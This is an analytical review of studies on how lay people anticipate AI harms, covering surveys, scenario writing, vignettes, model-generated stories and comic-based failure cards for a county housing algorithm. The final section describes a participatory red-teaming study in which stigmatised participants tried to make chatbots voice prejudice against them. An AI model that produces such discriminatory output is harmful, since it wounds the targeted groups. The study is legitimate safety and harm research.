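PARTICIP-AI, an online survey, requires every participant to think about doing without the technology, an option the Global AI Dialogues left groups little room to consider. Participants work alone, without a product card or role instructions. Each proposes a use for AI, then imagines the harms and benefits if companies develop it and if nobody does. Finally, they judge whether anyone should develop it.

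In *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) report the answers of 295 people in the United States recruited through Prolific. They aimed for equal numbers from five ethnic categories and two age bands, so white participants made up only 30 per cent. About 59 per cent of participants had at least a bachelor's degree. The recruitment criteria did not cover knowledge of AI, so a few specialists may have taken part, but on the whole the participants were closer to being laypeople than those who assessed Salieri. Half of the Particip-AI participants finished within about 25 minutes.

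### From an idea to a verdict

Participants first read about "Tech-X", an invented technology much like the chatbots and image generators of the time. They then read about "Tech-X 10", a version from five to ten years in the future that had expert knowledge and was connected to other devices. They listed tasks for each and picked the task they thought AI would change most drastically.

For that task, participants listed the benefits, the harms if somebody misused the technology and the harms if it failed. They also named the people it would affect most and rated the size of each effect. The scale included examples to keep ratings comparable. The examples of benefits ranged from a free meal to stopping a war or curing a disease, and those of harms from jaywalking to terrorism.

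The next instruction asked participants to imagine that "Tech-X / Tech-X 10 was never used" for the task. They described how banning or not developing this application would harm and benefit people, and rated the harms and benefits. They gave their verdict only after this, along with how confident they were and how likely others were to agree.

One participant chose grocery shopping as a use for AI because it could make people's diets healthier. If the technology were misused, the participant wrote, people "would become more unhealthy". The harm of not having it was that people "would have to spend a day each week to buy groceries", and the benefit was that they "would be forced to go outside and interact in society". The participant decided against developing it, with moderate confidence, and did not expect much agreement from others.

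The weekly shop is a chore in one answer and a source of company in the next. Asking people to imagine a world without the product makes them consider what it would replace, which they could easily overlook while thinking about how it might go wrong.

Another participant wanted AI to monitor their diet and keep track of food at home. They saw no harm in going without it and thought people might learn more about their own health without it, but they still wanted it developed.

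### What people wanted AI to do

Participants proposed about 2,000 tasks, from making abstract art out of a dog's picture to turning seawater into drinking water. For the present-day technology, 46 per cent of the tasks concerned personal life and 5 per cent concerned work. Hardly any addressed societal problems such as poverty or climate change, but that share rose to 9 per cent for the future version. Medicine was the most common field among the tasks participants picked for the rest of the survey.

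Mun and colleagues contrast this interest in personal life and society with the industry's focus on business. The wording of the question may explain some of the contrast. In their instructions to GPT-4 for sorting the answers, they quote the question as asking for tasks "that you might have Tech-X 10 help with". That wording will tend to make people think about their own everyday tasks. A question about what AI should do for their town or employer could have produced a very different list.

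### Harms that experts treated differently

When participants imagined misuse, about one in eight mentioned manipulation, and similar numbers mentioned misinformation and harm to mental health. When they imagined failure, they wrote more about money and physical injury. Mun and colleagues argue that regulators and academics have largely overlooked psychological harms, and that laws such as the EU's AI Act would not remedy them effectively.

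They also compared the answers with a list of social impacts that Irene Solaiman and other experts published in 2023. Participants raised distrust of technology, distrust of institutions and stalled progress, which the list left out or described in less detail. The experts gave more attention to environmental harm and the labour of people who prepare data for AI, which participants seldom mentioned.

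Distrust of institutions can harm people other than the user or the company. One participant expected a failing system to cause "decreased trust in the medical professionals", who may have had no part in building it. Only 17 of the 295 participants named such distrust as a harm of misuse, and 16 as a harm of failure. However, the category covering distrust and legal trouble had a higher average severity than economic harm, which participants mentioned far more often.

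This is reasonable evidence that lay people emphasize different harms than experts do, but weaker evidence that they found harms experts had missed. Mun and colleagues' phrase "additional or more detailed" covers both new harms and fuller accounts of old ones. The experts were also writing a general list, while each participant was thinking about one use.

### Whether imagining its absence changes the verdict

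The most common benefits of not developing a use concerned human growth, such as depending less on technology, learning skills and spending more time with other people. Job security came up in 18 per cent of answers. About one participant in six saw no harm in leaving the use undeveloped, and one in nine saw no benefit. In the end, 83 per cent wanted their use developed.

Mun and colleagues then estimated how well each rating predicted the verdict, holding the other ratings constant. The strongest predictor was the rated harm of *not* developing the use (coefficient 0.27), followed by the benefit of not developing it (−0.20) and the benefit of developing it (0.16). Ratings of harm from failure and misuse had no statistically significant effect on the yes-or-no verdict. Each coefficient has a standard error of 0.06 or 0.07, so the order of the top three is uncertain. When confidence is also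 counted, the gap between the harm of not developing the use (0.41) and the benefit of developing it (0.17) is clearer.

"How harmful would a ban be?" is close to "Should anyone develop this?", so somebody who wants the product will probably give matching answers whether or not picturing a world without it influenced them. Participants also rated the harm of a ban just before giving their verdict. The final question, as Mun and colleagues print it, reminds people of the harms of not developing the use without mentioning the benefits. General attitudes matter too. Of those who rejected their own use, 55 per cent had said at the start that Tech-X should not exist, compared with 14 per cent of all participants.

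A second survey comes closer to testing whether this exercise changes minds. In *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, an early version of a follow-up study, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) gave about 200 people one AI use each. Participants judged the use before and after listing the harms and benefits of developing it and of not developing it. The listing had almost no effect on their judgments. Approval of an AI lifestyle coach did fall, but only 20 people judged it, and with ten uses and several measures, one such result could easily be due to chance. Writing about a product's absence therefore seems useful for getting people to write down their reasons, but there is little sign that it changes their minds.

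### Ten assigned uses, including an AI lawyer

In the follow-up, *Why (Not) Use AI?*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) chose the uses themselves. They recruited 197 people through Prolific, again balancing the sample by ethnicity and age. Just over half had at least a bachelor's degree. They randomly assigned 100 participants to judge five systems that would do a person's job, and the other 97 to judge five that would give health advice.

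For each use, participants read a short description and said whether "a technology like this" should be developed. They gave their reasons, described what would change their minds, and said whether they would use it themselves. Mun and colleagues scored yes as 1 and no as −1. The table shows the averages as percentages.

| Assigned use | Wanted it developed | Would use it |
|---|---|---|
| IT support specialist | 83% | 89% |
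| Telemarketer | 63% | 46% |
| Interviewer for government benefits | 58% | 61% |
| Lawyer | 52% | 56% |
| Elementary school teacher | 38% | 43% |
| Nutrition optimiser | 93% | 85% |
| Healthier food swaps | 90% | 79% |
| Summaries of health research | 89% | 80% |
| Lifestyle coach | 81% | 70% |
| Medical advice before seeing a doctor | 67% | 62% |

The AI lawyer, which would advise clients on digital legal proceedings, split participants almost evenly. One person would turn against it if it put "too many human lawyers out of work". Answers about the lawyer referred to authority more often than answers about any other use, and often raised fairness.

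The researchers' short description of the AI telemarketer did not specify who the user was. A person who says they "would use" it could mean that they would hire it for a charity or that they would stay on the line when it calls, so the 46 per cent may combine answers to two different questions.

Asking people what would change their minds was useful because the answers often work as mitigations. One participant would accept the benefits interviewer if it only read and screened applications and did not make decisions. An agency could adopt that condition, and the participant thought of it without having to pretend to be a developer.

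### What explained disagreement

Mun and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort people's reasons into cost-benefit reasoning, which weighs outcomes, and rule-based reasoning, which treats an action as right or wrong in itself. On a sample of 100 answers, its labels agreed almost perfectly with human ones. Rule-based reasoning appeared in 30 per cent of the answers about the teacher and 22 per cent of those about the lawyer. One participant wrote of the teacher that "a human touch is 100% necessary". More than 90 per cent of answers about IT support and the nutrition optimiser weighed costs and benefits, and those two uses caused the least disagreement. The researchers suggest that people may agree more when they reason in the same way.

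This explanation is weaker than it seems, because disagreement over a yes-or-no question depends almost entirely on how many people say yes. If yes counts as 1 and no as −1, the standard deviation is √(1 − m²), where m is the average. For the lawyer, m is 0.04 and the standard deviation is almost exactly 1, the maximum. For the nutrition optimiser, m is 0.86 and it is 0.51. Mun and colleagues multiplied each answer by the person's confidence, but this made little difference because confidence was similar across uses. The two uses with the least disagreement were also very popular, so their finding about agreement largely reflects approval.

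Rules and refusal are linked, but the direction is unclear. People may reject an AI teacher because of a rule, or they may dislike the idea first and then look for a rule to justify rejecting it. It is also much easier to think of a rule against AI teachers than one that requires them, as Mun and colleagues partly concede in the early version. Participants' answers to questionnaires on empathy and moral outlook hardly predicted their type of reasoning, so the use itself seems to matter more than the kind of person judging it.

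Some disagreement did relate to participants' characteristics. With other characteristics held constant, approval of the job-replacing systems was about 24 percentage points lower among women and other non-male participants than among men. PARTICIP-AI had also found women less favourable, so this pattern does not depend on who chooses the use. In the follow-up, frequent users of generative AI were more favourable, and people who scored high on "AI ethics" were less so. The "AI ethics" score was based on statements such as "I am always alert to the abuse of AI technology", so it measures wariness at least as much as knowledge.

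### Invented and assigned uses

People approved of 83 per cent of the uses they invented and about 71 per cent of those they were assigned. Most of this gap disappears when the subjects are similar, so fondness for their own ideas may explain little of it. For example, they approved of 86 per cent of invented uses for personal life and 84 per cent of assigned health uses. The gap is wider for work, at 72 per cent for invented uses and 59 per cent for assigned ones, but only about 32 people had picked a use related to work, and some of those uses would help workers instead of replacing them.

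Overall approval was therefore lower in the follow-up largely because the researchers devoted half of that study to AI replacing workers. Many other things also changed between the two studies.

| | PARTICIP-AI | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Uses each person judged | One, their own | Five, assigned |
| People judging each use | Usually one | 97 or 100 |
| Subject | Anything | A job or health advice |
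| Technology | Present or future, including devices | Text-based, with no physical machine |
| Task before the verdict | Listing and rating harms and benefits | Reading a description |
| Pay per hour | $9.67 | $12 |

The studies had different participants, and the papers appeared about a year apart, when many Americans were still getting used to chatbots. PARTICIP-AI participants had picked the task that AI would change most drastically, which may not have been the one they wanted most. The researchers adapted the assigned health uses from answers to PARTICIP-AI and from an earlier scenario-writing study, so the distinction between assigned and invented uses is not sharp.

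The harms are even harder to compare, because participants in the follow-up didn't have to list any and the researchers sorted reasons into different categories. A cleaner test would have a stranger go through the same steps as the inventor for each invented use. If the inventor of the grocery system listed fewer harms than the stranger did, that would be decent evidence that people are less critical of their own ideas.

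The two approaches are useful to an organiser in different ways. People who invent a use reveal what they need, and they know the circumstances, down to how often they shop. But their verdicts are hard to compare, because one person is judging a grocery service and another a diet tracker. Assigning the same AI lawyer to 100 people makes their verdicts much easier to compare.

### What people lose and gain by working alone

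Participants who work alone avoid production blocking, and no colleague can veto a harm or decide how to word it. Their answers are also independent of one another, which avoids the Salieri study's problem of having one team per condition. Based on the median completion time, payments to PARTICIP-AI's 295 participants came to about $1,200. Govers and colleagues paid 82 people £1,640.

A drawback of the survey is that nobody asks participants what their answers mean. One participant wrote "More people would be hurt", and about a tenth of the answers on failure were similarly general. The grocery shopper wrote that misuse would make people more unhealthy, which is too vague for a developer to act on. In a workshop, someone might have asked how. The shopper might have replied that a snack company could pay to have its crisps in every basket, and a third person could have suggested a ban on paid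 placement.

Organisers also cannot see how people arrive at their answers. One answer listed "Patient harm and safety risks, Deterioration of healthcare trust" and several more items in the same style, which reads as though a chatbot may have helped. Mun and colleagues checked data quality by hand, but they acknowledge that reliable answers from an online crowd are hard to guarantee.

Neither study included groups, so neither shows how much discussion would have added. Mun and colleagues propose studying group discussion next. The obvious design is to have people write alone first, then bring some of them together to discuss the answers that nobody can interpret. This would keep the early ideas free of production blocking and give the group something more useful to do than start another list.

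## Scenarios, stories and vignettes: more and less freedom to imagine

PARTICIP-AI participants could propose any use for AI, but then answered separate questions about benefits, misuse and failure. Other researchers ask people to write a whole story about a technology, to read one before listing harms, or to read a paragraph and tick boxes. People have much more freedom to invent in some of these formats than in others. There is little evidence that people who can invent more also anticipate more, though it seems natural to expect it.

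### Writing a story set five years ahead

Participants have the most freedom in the method proposed in *Scenario-based sociotechnical envisioning (SSE)* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2026). The method is meant to supplement existing risk assessments and to move regulators and companies beyond compliance and checklists. "Sociotechnical" means the stories should cover the people and institutions around a technology as well as the technology itself.

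The organisers choose a technology, and each participant writes a scenario of about 300 words on its effects in five years' time. *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024), an earlier study in the same line of research, defines a scenario as a short story with a setting, a plot and characters with their own motives and goals. The researchers then read the participants' stories, note the impacts in each and group similar ones under broader themes. According to the *Guidebook on Scenario-Based Sociotechnical Envisioning*, the method works best with writers who differ in expertise and experience.

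For *Anticipating Impacts* (2023), Kieslich and colleagues had 119 news consumers, content creators and technology developers in the European Union write about generative AI in the news. Only the news consumers were lay participants in the ordinary sense. In *My Future with My Chatbot* (2024), 106 people in the United States wrote about personal chatbots. An assessor can't list a general-purpose chatbot's uses in advance, but each writer can describe how one might fit into a life like their own. The impacts in these stories varied with the writers' demographic characteristics and their attitudes to AI.

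Such differences are easy to overinterpret. A 300-word story has room for one or two harms, and writers tend to pick those that make a good plot. A developer who writes about a journalist losing her job may still be concerned about disinformation. Surveying everyone about both harms would be a much better way to compare groups. The stories can add the circumstances of a harm, such as who finds out first and what they do about it.

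A story can also test a mitigation. For *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026), researchers had a language model write a story about a harm and then rewrite it as if certain measures were law. One measure required news publishers to provide tools for identifying AI-generated articles. This exercise would also suit a workshop, because participants rewriting the story must work out who would use the tool and when. But whoever writes the story decides how it ends. The researchers also told the model to leave out solutions and not to let characters reflect on what had happened, which could make any law appear less effective.

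### Ticking boxes under a vignette

ECHO does not ask participants to invent anything. Tantalaki and colleagues wanted to know which harms people associate with particular biases, meaning faults that enter an AI system through its data, design, testing or use. GPT-4 drafted vignettes, or short invented cases, about disease diagnosis and hiring, and the researchers refined them. In one, a company called TechNova screens applicants with a system trained on data about past employees, most of them men from elite universities. The system often rejects women and people from small towns who have the right skills.

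The researchers combined five biases with four stakeholders in each field, making 40 combinations. The hiring stakeholders, for example, were an applicant, marginalised groups of applicants, the system's developer and the company. The participants were 251 students at two European universities. Most studied science or engineering, mainly computer science, and a smaller group studied psychology. Tantalaki and colleagues describe the students' answers as lay perceptions, although all the students had first attended a one-hour lecture on AI bias and harm.

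Each student read two vignettes and chose up to two harms for each from a list of nine, including lost opportunities, extra work and loss of privacy. When the stakeholder was a patient or an applicant, students also answered a question about harms to that person's social group, such as stereotyping. The lists came from a 2023 taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues. ChatGPT answered the same questions, and the researchers pooled its answers with the students'.

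The table shows how often participants chose the leading harm in each field.

| Bias | What goes wrong | Patient: worse health or well-being | Applicant: lost opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | The data leave some people out | 60% | 58% |
| Measurement | The system uses a poor stand-in for what matters | 63% | 72% |
| Algorithmic | The model is too simple | 80% | 42% |
| Evaluation | Developers test it on too narrow a sample | 56% | 72% |
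| Deployment | People use it for something it wasn't designed to do | 47% | 44% |

The harms people expected seem to depend more on the field where the system was used than on its bias. Whatever the bias, they expected the diagnostic system to harm patients' health and the hiring system to make applicants miss out on jobs. This is sensible but not very informative, partly because the vignettes already describe the harm. The TechNova vignette ends with qualified applicants being rejected, so a student can choose "Missing out on job opportunities because the AI wrongly assesses your qualifications" just by understanding the paragraph, without having to anticipate anything.

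The questions about developers required more imagination because the vignettes hardly mention developers. Nine of 16 participants expected the developer of a hiring system to lose control when a company used the system for something it wasn't designed to do. When the testing had been too narrow, eight of 17 expected the developer to have extra work.

Tantalaki and colleagues also tested whether the choice of harms varied with the type of bias. They ran eight tests, one for each stakeholder in each field, and only the one for groups of patients gave a clear result (p = 0.001). Four others had p-values between 0.07 and 0.10, and counted as significant only because the researchers set a lenient threshold of 0.10. At that threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result in eight tests, so the type of bias probably makes some difference, but with only about 16 answers per vignette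 it is hard to say for which stakeholders.

A second round of tests looked for individual harms that people chose unusually often. One link it highlighted, between unrepresentative hiring data and "technology-facilitated violence" against the developer, came from two of 17 participants (12 per cent). Tantalaki and colleagues acknowledge that some participants chose this harm when a vignette contained no violence, so the link may reflect a misunderstanding.

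### Reading a story before listing harms

In *Speculative Model Risk in Healthcare AI*, Zhao, Schumacher and colleagues (2025) gave participants stories to read and then let them write their own answers. Another version of the paper is titled *Telling Speculative Stories*.

Language models wrote the stories, starting from 38 ideas for health products that the researchers collected from *Wired* articles, product descriptions and medical papers. GPT-4o wrote a specification for each product and then ten situations in which someone might use it. Each situation included a user, a person affected, an expected benefit, a potential harm and a way for things to go wrong. A model then acted out the situation turn by turn, playing both people and tracking events around them. It recorded what the characters said, did and privately thought. Finally, a model condensed this record into a story of about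 five sentences.

One of the products, MoodCapture, estimates a patient's risk of depression from video before an online therapy session. In the researchers' example, a student called Jordan smiles to hide her distress and gets a low score. Her therapist trusts the score, skips the questions about suicide and advises her on managing her workload.

The 45 participants were interested in AI ethics and model cards (documents that describe an AI model's purpose and limits) or had taken courses on them. Thirty-nine came from computing, data or electrical engineering, and the other six from nursing, medicine, law, education and music. After a tutorial, everyone filled in part of a model card for a health product, describing at least two good uses and two bad ones, with mitigations for the bad ones.

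The researchers randomly assigned 15 people to each of three conditions. The control group started on the card straight after the tutorial. The second group first read one story about a benefit and one about a harm. The third group spent about 15 minutes with AI characters who discussed such stories. One character moderated and asked the questions, two answered as experts from different professions, and the participant could join in. Participants did not discuss the product with each other, so the study did not test how a human group would use a story.

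Coders sorted the harms using the same taxonomy as ECHO, this time including harms to society.

| | No story | Story only | Story and AI discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms written | 62 | 69 | 68 |
| Kinds of harm | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Share in the three commonest kinds | 79% | 61% | 43% |
| Shannon entropy | 2.33 | 2.93 | 3.70 |

The three most common kinds of harm were the same in every condition: damage to health or well-being, poor service and loss of privacy. Shannon entropy measures how evenly answers are spread across the kinds of harm. It is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of harms of kind i. Raising 2 to the power of H gives the number of equally common kinds that would produce the same score. That number is about 5 for the control group, 7.6 for those who only read the stories and 13 for those who also had the discussion.

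The paper's abstract gives a different figure, 58.3 per cent, for the share of harms the control group anticipated that concerned privacy or well-being. That figure comes from a smaller comparison of 18 people, described in the main text. Among the 45 people in the appendix, it was 55 per cent.

Zhao and colleagues report a t-statistic of about 686 for the difference in entropy between the first and third groups, which is too large for any comparison of 30 people to justify. They used bootstrapping, drawing many new samples from the same data to see how much a result varies, and they seem to have treated each new sample as new evidence. A rough calculation from the published counts gives a difference of 1.37 with a standard error of about 0.17, if each harm is independent. The harms aren't quite independent, because each person wrote several, but a difference this large is still unlikely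 to be due to chance.

The count of 17 kinds is less reliable, because four of them appeared only once and some are hard to tell apart, such as "alienation" and "alienating social groups". In the smaller comparison, two coders agreed only moderately on how to classify harms (Cohen's kappa of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement).

It is also unclear what caused the wider spread. GPT-4o had to supply a potential harm for every story, which makes it hard to accept Zhao and colleagues' argument that the language models only prompt people's imagination and do not identify harms themselves. GPT-4o's instructions suggested stereotyped predictions, violations of privacy, missing consent and neglect of people's cultures. Participants mentioned stereotyping twice without a story and seven times after reading one, and they may have been repeating what they had read. The third group also heard the AI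 experts' opinions and had more time to think about the product before writing.

A simulation in the same paper makes copying look more likely. Zhao and colleagues had a language model answer as 150 invented people, and they regard the similar results as supporting evidence. In the discussion condition, the model first received a debate about risks that included cultural bias. Cultural harms then made up 34 of its 193 answers, compared with none in the other two conditions. People may copy less readily than a language model, but the mechanism could easily be the same.

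The stories can still be useful. One participant, who had struggled to think of risks, said the story "shifted my focus to the negative aspect of things", which might help a facilitator with a silent group. But the stories helped by giving people material, and the study gives no reason to think that more freedom would have done the same.

### A therapy chatbot in all three formats

The same product can appear in a scenario, a story and a vignette. One of ECHO's vignettes describes a chatbot meant to help therapists by flagging signs of depression and anxiety. Some clinics let it decide on its own who receives therapy, and it misses patients who hide their symptoms.

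Suppose someone wrote a scenario about it that included this passage:

> It is March 2031, and Janet has run the front desk for nineteen years. She can usually tell who needs to see someone today. Mr Pell comes in to ask whether the clinic still has a piano. It never had one. She used to walk people like him down the corridor and knock on a door, but the chatbot books every session now, so she gives him the card with the web address. He thanks her and puts it in his hat.

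The chatbot makes no mistake here, because Mr Pell never uses it. The clinic has lost an informal way of getting help that probably wasn't on any diagram of how the clinic worked. Once somebody notices this, a simple mitigation is to let Janet book an urgent session. But a researcher coding the story could easily file it under "missed diagnosis" or "effects on jobs", in which case readers of the final list wouldn't learn about the corridor.

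In Zhao and colleagues' format, a participant might first read about Jordan and then fill in who uses the chatbot, what information it receives, what it does and what happens as a result. The participant might write that a clinic uses the chatbot with a farmer who mentions only his bad back and poor sleep, and that the chatbot refers him to a physiotherapist. A developer could test this case quickly. The case also repeats Jordan's story with a different patient, since both people hide their distress and the chatbot relies on what they say. Janet is unlikely to appear, because the form starts with someone who uses the system.

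In ECHO's results for this chatbot, 47 per cent of participants chose worse health or well-being when they imagined being the patient, and 42 per cent chose alienation. They chose alienation more often than their answers about the other biases would suggest, perhaps because the chatbot had replaced a person. Mr Pell's experience would fit either answer, but ticking a box wouldn't record what happened to him. However, a clinic could show the same vignette to its patients and therapists and compare their answers within minutes, which it couldn't do with 300-word stories.

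The formats also direct attention to different people. A scenario writer can make anybody the main character, including a receptionist no one had thought of as a stakeholder. ECHO's stakeholders were fixed before the students arrived. Tantalaki and colleagues also left harms to society at large off ECHO's list because they are hard to trace to a particular bias, so participants could not have selected a harm such as the chatbot leading a health service to train fewer therapists.

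### Whether more freedom gives better anticipation

"Better" could mean a wider range of harms, more specific ones or more plausible ones, and a format that improves one of these can worsen another.

Only Zhao and colleagues compared the range of harms between conditions. Everyone filled in the same card, but the control group, which received no stories, covered the fewest kinds of harm, while participants who received the most material covered the most. Without such material, people seem to write down the harms they already associate with a technology, some of which may come from science fiction. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed young adults about science fiction's influence and distinguished between what people can imagine and what they think is likely. A participant writing freely can produce a vivid story about machines taking over without expecting it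 to happen.

Answers can also cover more kinds of harm because participants stray from the product they were given. Zhao and colleagues quote one story participant on biased recruitment software and another on explicit deepfake videos, but they say they assigned story participants only three products, all for health. Someone in the control group also strayed, writing about a system that predicts who will default on an agreement. If the counts include answers like these, some of the additional kinds of harm are of no use to a developer of health software.

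Specificity is harder to judge because none of the three projects seems to have scored it. Zhao and colleagues use quotations to argue that control participants wrote about abstract harms while story participants tied theirs to individuals, but the quotations don't show this clearly. The control participant who wrote about default also pointed out that the system would be unfair to people who don't naturally smile, which is more specific than a story participant's remark that "diagnosis should be different for different peoples". The strict form probably increased specificity more than the stories did, since everyone had to name a user, an input and an outcome.

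Plausibility received the least attention. Kieslich and colleagues expect scenario writers to aim for it, but that doesn't establish whether the scenarios are plausible. ECHO's percentages show how many people chose a harm, and 16 students can agree on an unlikely one. Zhao and colleagues say they measured the breadth of the harms, not whether they were correct, severe or practical to act on. They had language models judge how realistic the stories participants read were, but not the harms participants then wrote. Outsiders could rate stories by news consumers and developers for plausibility and severity, as people did with a language model's stories for *Simulating Policy Impacts*.

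The Salieri workshops come closest to providing evidence on freedom and plausibility together. Empathy Mapping did better than the blank canvas there, but the Futures Wheel did not, so adding structure can help but doesn't always.

For an organiser, the order of the formats may matter more than the choice between them. People could write their own stories first and see ECHO's list only at the end, to find the kinds of harm that no story covered. The list would need to include the harms to society that Tantalaki and colleagues removed, and an empty box for harms that aren't on it.

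## AI Failure Cards: people who already live with the system

Most participants in the workshops described so far had to guess how a product would affect people. In *AI Failure Cards*, Tang, Zhi and colleagues (2024) worked with people who already knew the effects of an algorithm that a US county had been using for more than three years to rank homeless people for housing.

The researchers call it the Housing Allocation Algorithm, or HAA. County staff check that an applicant is eligible and then run HAA on personal data from the county's records. It makes three predictions about the next twelve months if the applicant stays homeless: how likely they are to visit an emergency room more than four times, to have a mental health inpatient stay funded by Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), and to go to jail. The predictions produce a score that affects the applicant's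 place on a waiting list. Staff can sometimes use a second assessment based on applicants' own answers, but the county generally discourages this.

### Three decks of cards

Two service providers who dealt regularly with both HAA and local homeless people helped design the cards and co-authored the paper. The Onboarding Cards use comic strips to explain how HAA works. Each of the seven Failure Cards has a four-panel story about someone HAA harms, followed by a question about what could help people in that situation. The nine Mitigation Cards briefly describe possible remedies, from technical changes to social ones.

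Tang and colleagues chose comics because many homeless participants had difficulty reading. The researchers drew every panel beforehand, so participants discussed a finished story instead of filling in blanks.

The service providers collected 45 real accounts of people HAA had harmed. The team grouped the accounts by cause and wrote a new story, with invented characters, for each of seven causes. This protected the privacy of the people in the original accounts.

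| Failure | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Intervention versus prediction | An accurate prediction still leads to a bad decision |
| Problematic proxies | HAA predicts something that is a poor stand-in for need |
| Distribution shift | The people HAA scores differ from those in its training data |
| Limits to prediction | A person's life changes in a way no model could foresee |
| Disparate performance | Predictions are worse for some groups than for others |
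| Lack of contestability | People have no workable way to challenge a score |
| Goodhart's law | People adapt to the scoring in ways that defeat its purpose |

These seven causes closely match a list of flaws in predictive systems that Wang, Kapoor and others published in 2022. The match may mean the list is good, but the team was already using such lists when it sorted the accounts, and could easily have left out any account that fitted none of the causes.

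The Mitigation Cards were meant to keep groups away from solutions that nobody could carry out. The researchers also added ideas from earlier sessions, so a homeless participant could respond to a caseworker's suggestion without having to face the caseworker. This is a sensible precaution when participants depend on caseworkers for help. With these prompts, however, it is hard to tell which remedies people would have thought of on their own.

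Twenty-two people took part: eleven with experience of homelessness (four were homeless at the time), eight frontline workers and service providers, and three policy advocates. Each of the six workshops included only one of these groups, and two more people gave individual interviews because others had not turned up. Sessions lasted 96 minutes on average, and participants received $60. Fourteen had no education beyond high school, whereas everyone in the Salieri and ArcLight workshops had a degree. The AI Failure Cards participants were not AI experts, but many knew a great deal about how the county handled housing.

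### Charlie's card

The card on problematic proxies is about Charlie, who is homeless and refuses mental health services after experiencing violence in institutions. HAA counts a hospital stay for mental health as a sign of vulnerability, so avoiding hospital lowers Charlie's score and chance of getting housing.

Charlie probably won't go into hospital next year, so HAA's prediction may be correct, but hospital stays are the wrong measure of need. Predicting them more accurately would only increase HAA's confidence that Charlie can wait.

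One man with experience of homelessness pointed out that he and many others avoid emergency rooms because of the cost, which is a reason besides trauma for the missing records. In another group, a service provider said, "There are lots of Charlie[s]." Someone else who worked with homeless people explained that people often say no when asked directly about domestic violence, and that some recognise abuse only after telling a few stories about their lives.

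Participants proposed letting workers describe an applicant's situation in words and letting outreach or shelter staff argue for someone with a low score. One service provider wanted HAA to count visits from street medical teams, because people who distrust hospitals often accept care from these teams, which already keep records. This suggestion is particularly good because a developer could test it by checking how many low-scoring applicants appear in those records. But a developer couldn't carry it out alone, and an advocate warned that data-sharing agreements of this kind are rare and difficult to arrange.

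The other cards also reminded people of cases they knew. A man who had come from another county thought HAA had misjudged him because the local county had no records on him. After reading about a person whose circumstances changed overnight, an advocate wanted the county to check in with applicants regularly. But another participant's caseworker had said she already had far too many clients, so the extra check-ins would need funding.

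Some participants objected to the whole approach. One said the county should open more shelters and hospitals instead of developing AI tools, and another said the real cause of homelessness was unemployment. The Salieri and ArcLight instructions would have made such objections hard to record, because they called for risks that developers could address. Tang and colleagues report the objections and recommend that governments consult affected communities before buying a system.

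### What experience adds to imagination

A thoughtful engineer could have invented Charlie, but would have been much less likely to think of a harm that one service provider described, which occurs after HAA has worked as intended. Someone with a severe drug problem who moves into a home alone may be at greater risk of an overdose, because they have left the community that looked out for them. The service provider still wanted such people to have housing, but suggested models other than placing each person alone.

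People who live with the system can also tell researchers what they already do about its failures. Workers bring cases they consider wrong to the county's regular case conferences, and a small group of them wrote an alternative assessment with more careful questions. When someone doesn't qualify, one worker avoids saying so and tells them, "Sorry, we just have too many people waiting." Tang and colleagues count this as considerate care, and it probably hurts less. But an applicant who hears only about the queue may never learn that there was a score to challenge.

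A person's own account is better evidence of what happened than of why it happened. The man from another county knew he had no housing, but he couldn't see HAA's calculation, so his explanation about missing records is a reasonable inference. People can also report only harms that they or people they know have encountered, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their cards may leave out failures nobody has noticed yet.

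The researchers' conclusion that the cards improved participants' understanding of HAA is less well supported. They base it on what people said in the sessions, and they neither tested anyone's knowledge before and after nor ran a group without cards. A participant who mentions emergency room visits after seeing a card about them may already have known about them.

Workshop organisers can draw on participants' experience even when the product is invented. Nobody has used ArcLight, the kidney-allocation system, but a dialysis patient knows how waiting for a kidney affects a family, and would add far more to a discussion of the card than another software engineer.

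### What an invented person or product protects people from

Charlie's card lets participants discuss why someone might avoid a psychiatric hospital without saying whether they have been in one. Tang and colleagues asked people to share related experiences, and several did, but everyone else could still take part by saying what Charlie needed.

Speaking honestly about a real system can also have consequences for participants. One service provider said of assessments that seemed wrong, "I don't really care what the assessment says," which could be risky to say in front of a manager. An applicant who complains about HAA may worry about losing a place on the list, even if the worry is unfounded. The researchers said they were independent of the county and held separate sessions for workers and applicants. The organisers of a workshop on Larder, the kitchen camera, need fewer precautions because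 no participant's housing depends on what they say about it.

An invented product protects participants less when it concerns something that has hurt them. A widower may find it painful to read about a chatbot for lonely people, even if the company is fictional. Tang and colleagues worked with their community co-authors and church staff to avoid causing distress, but they do not report measuring distress.

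In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) did measure it, in a harsher setting. Red-teaming means trying to make an AI system misbehave so that its developers can fix it. The 20 participants, aged 19 to 38, were students at or graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul. Many Koreans regard them as inferior to graduates of prestigious universities in the capital. The participants spent up to 45 minutes trying to get chatbots to express this prejudice, and answered questionnaires before and after.

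| Measure | Change | Size (Cohen's *d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative feelings | Rose | 1.00 |
| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 0.71 |
| Regard for their own group | Fell | 0.47 |

Cohen's *d* is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, and 0.8 or more is usually considered large. Five people reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Another participant found the insults hard to dismiss because chatbots are trained on what society as a whole has written, so "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me". A participant who never got a chatbot to say anything discriminatory still felt ashamed of having repeatedly tried to make it call people like themselves inferior.

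Kim and colleagues found no significant change in personal self-esteem and suggest that participants may have protected themselves psychologically. This is hard to establish with 20 people, because a modest decline could easily go undetected in a sample that small. The reported test statistic implies that self-esteem fell by about 0.27 on the same scale.

Most participants were still positive about the experience and willing to do it again, and 14 of them wanted more time. They felt proud of finding faults that outsiders might miss, became more critical of chatbots' answers, and hoped their work would protect others. Participants described these benefits in interviews with the people who ran the study, whereas the evidence of harm comes from standard questionnaires. Politeness may therefore have influenced what they said, but it would be wrong to dismiss the benefits for that reason.

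The researchers also excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, so workshops without this screening might see worse reactions. The study had no control group and no follow-up, so it is unclear how much of the distress the topic caused and how long it lasted.

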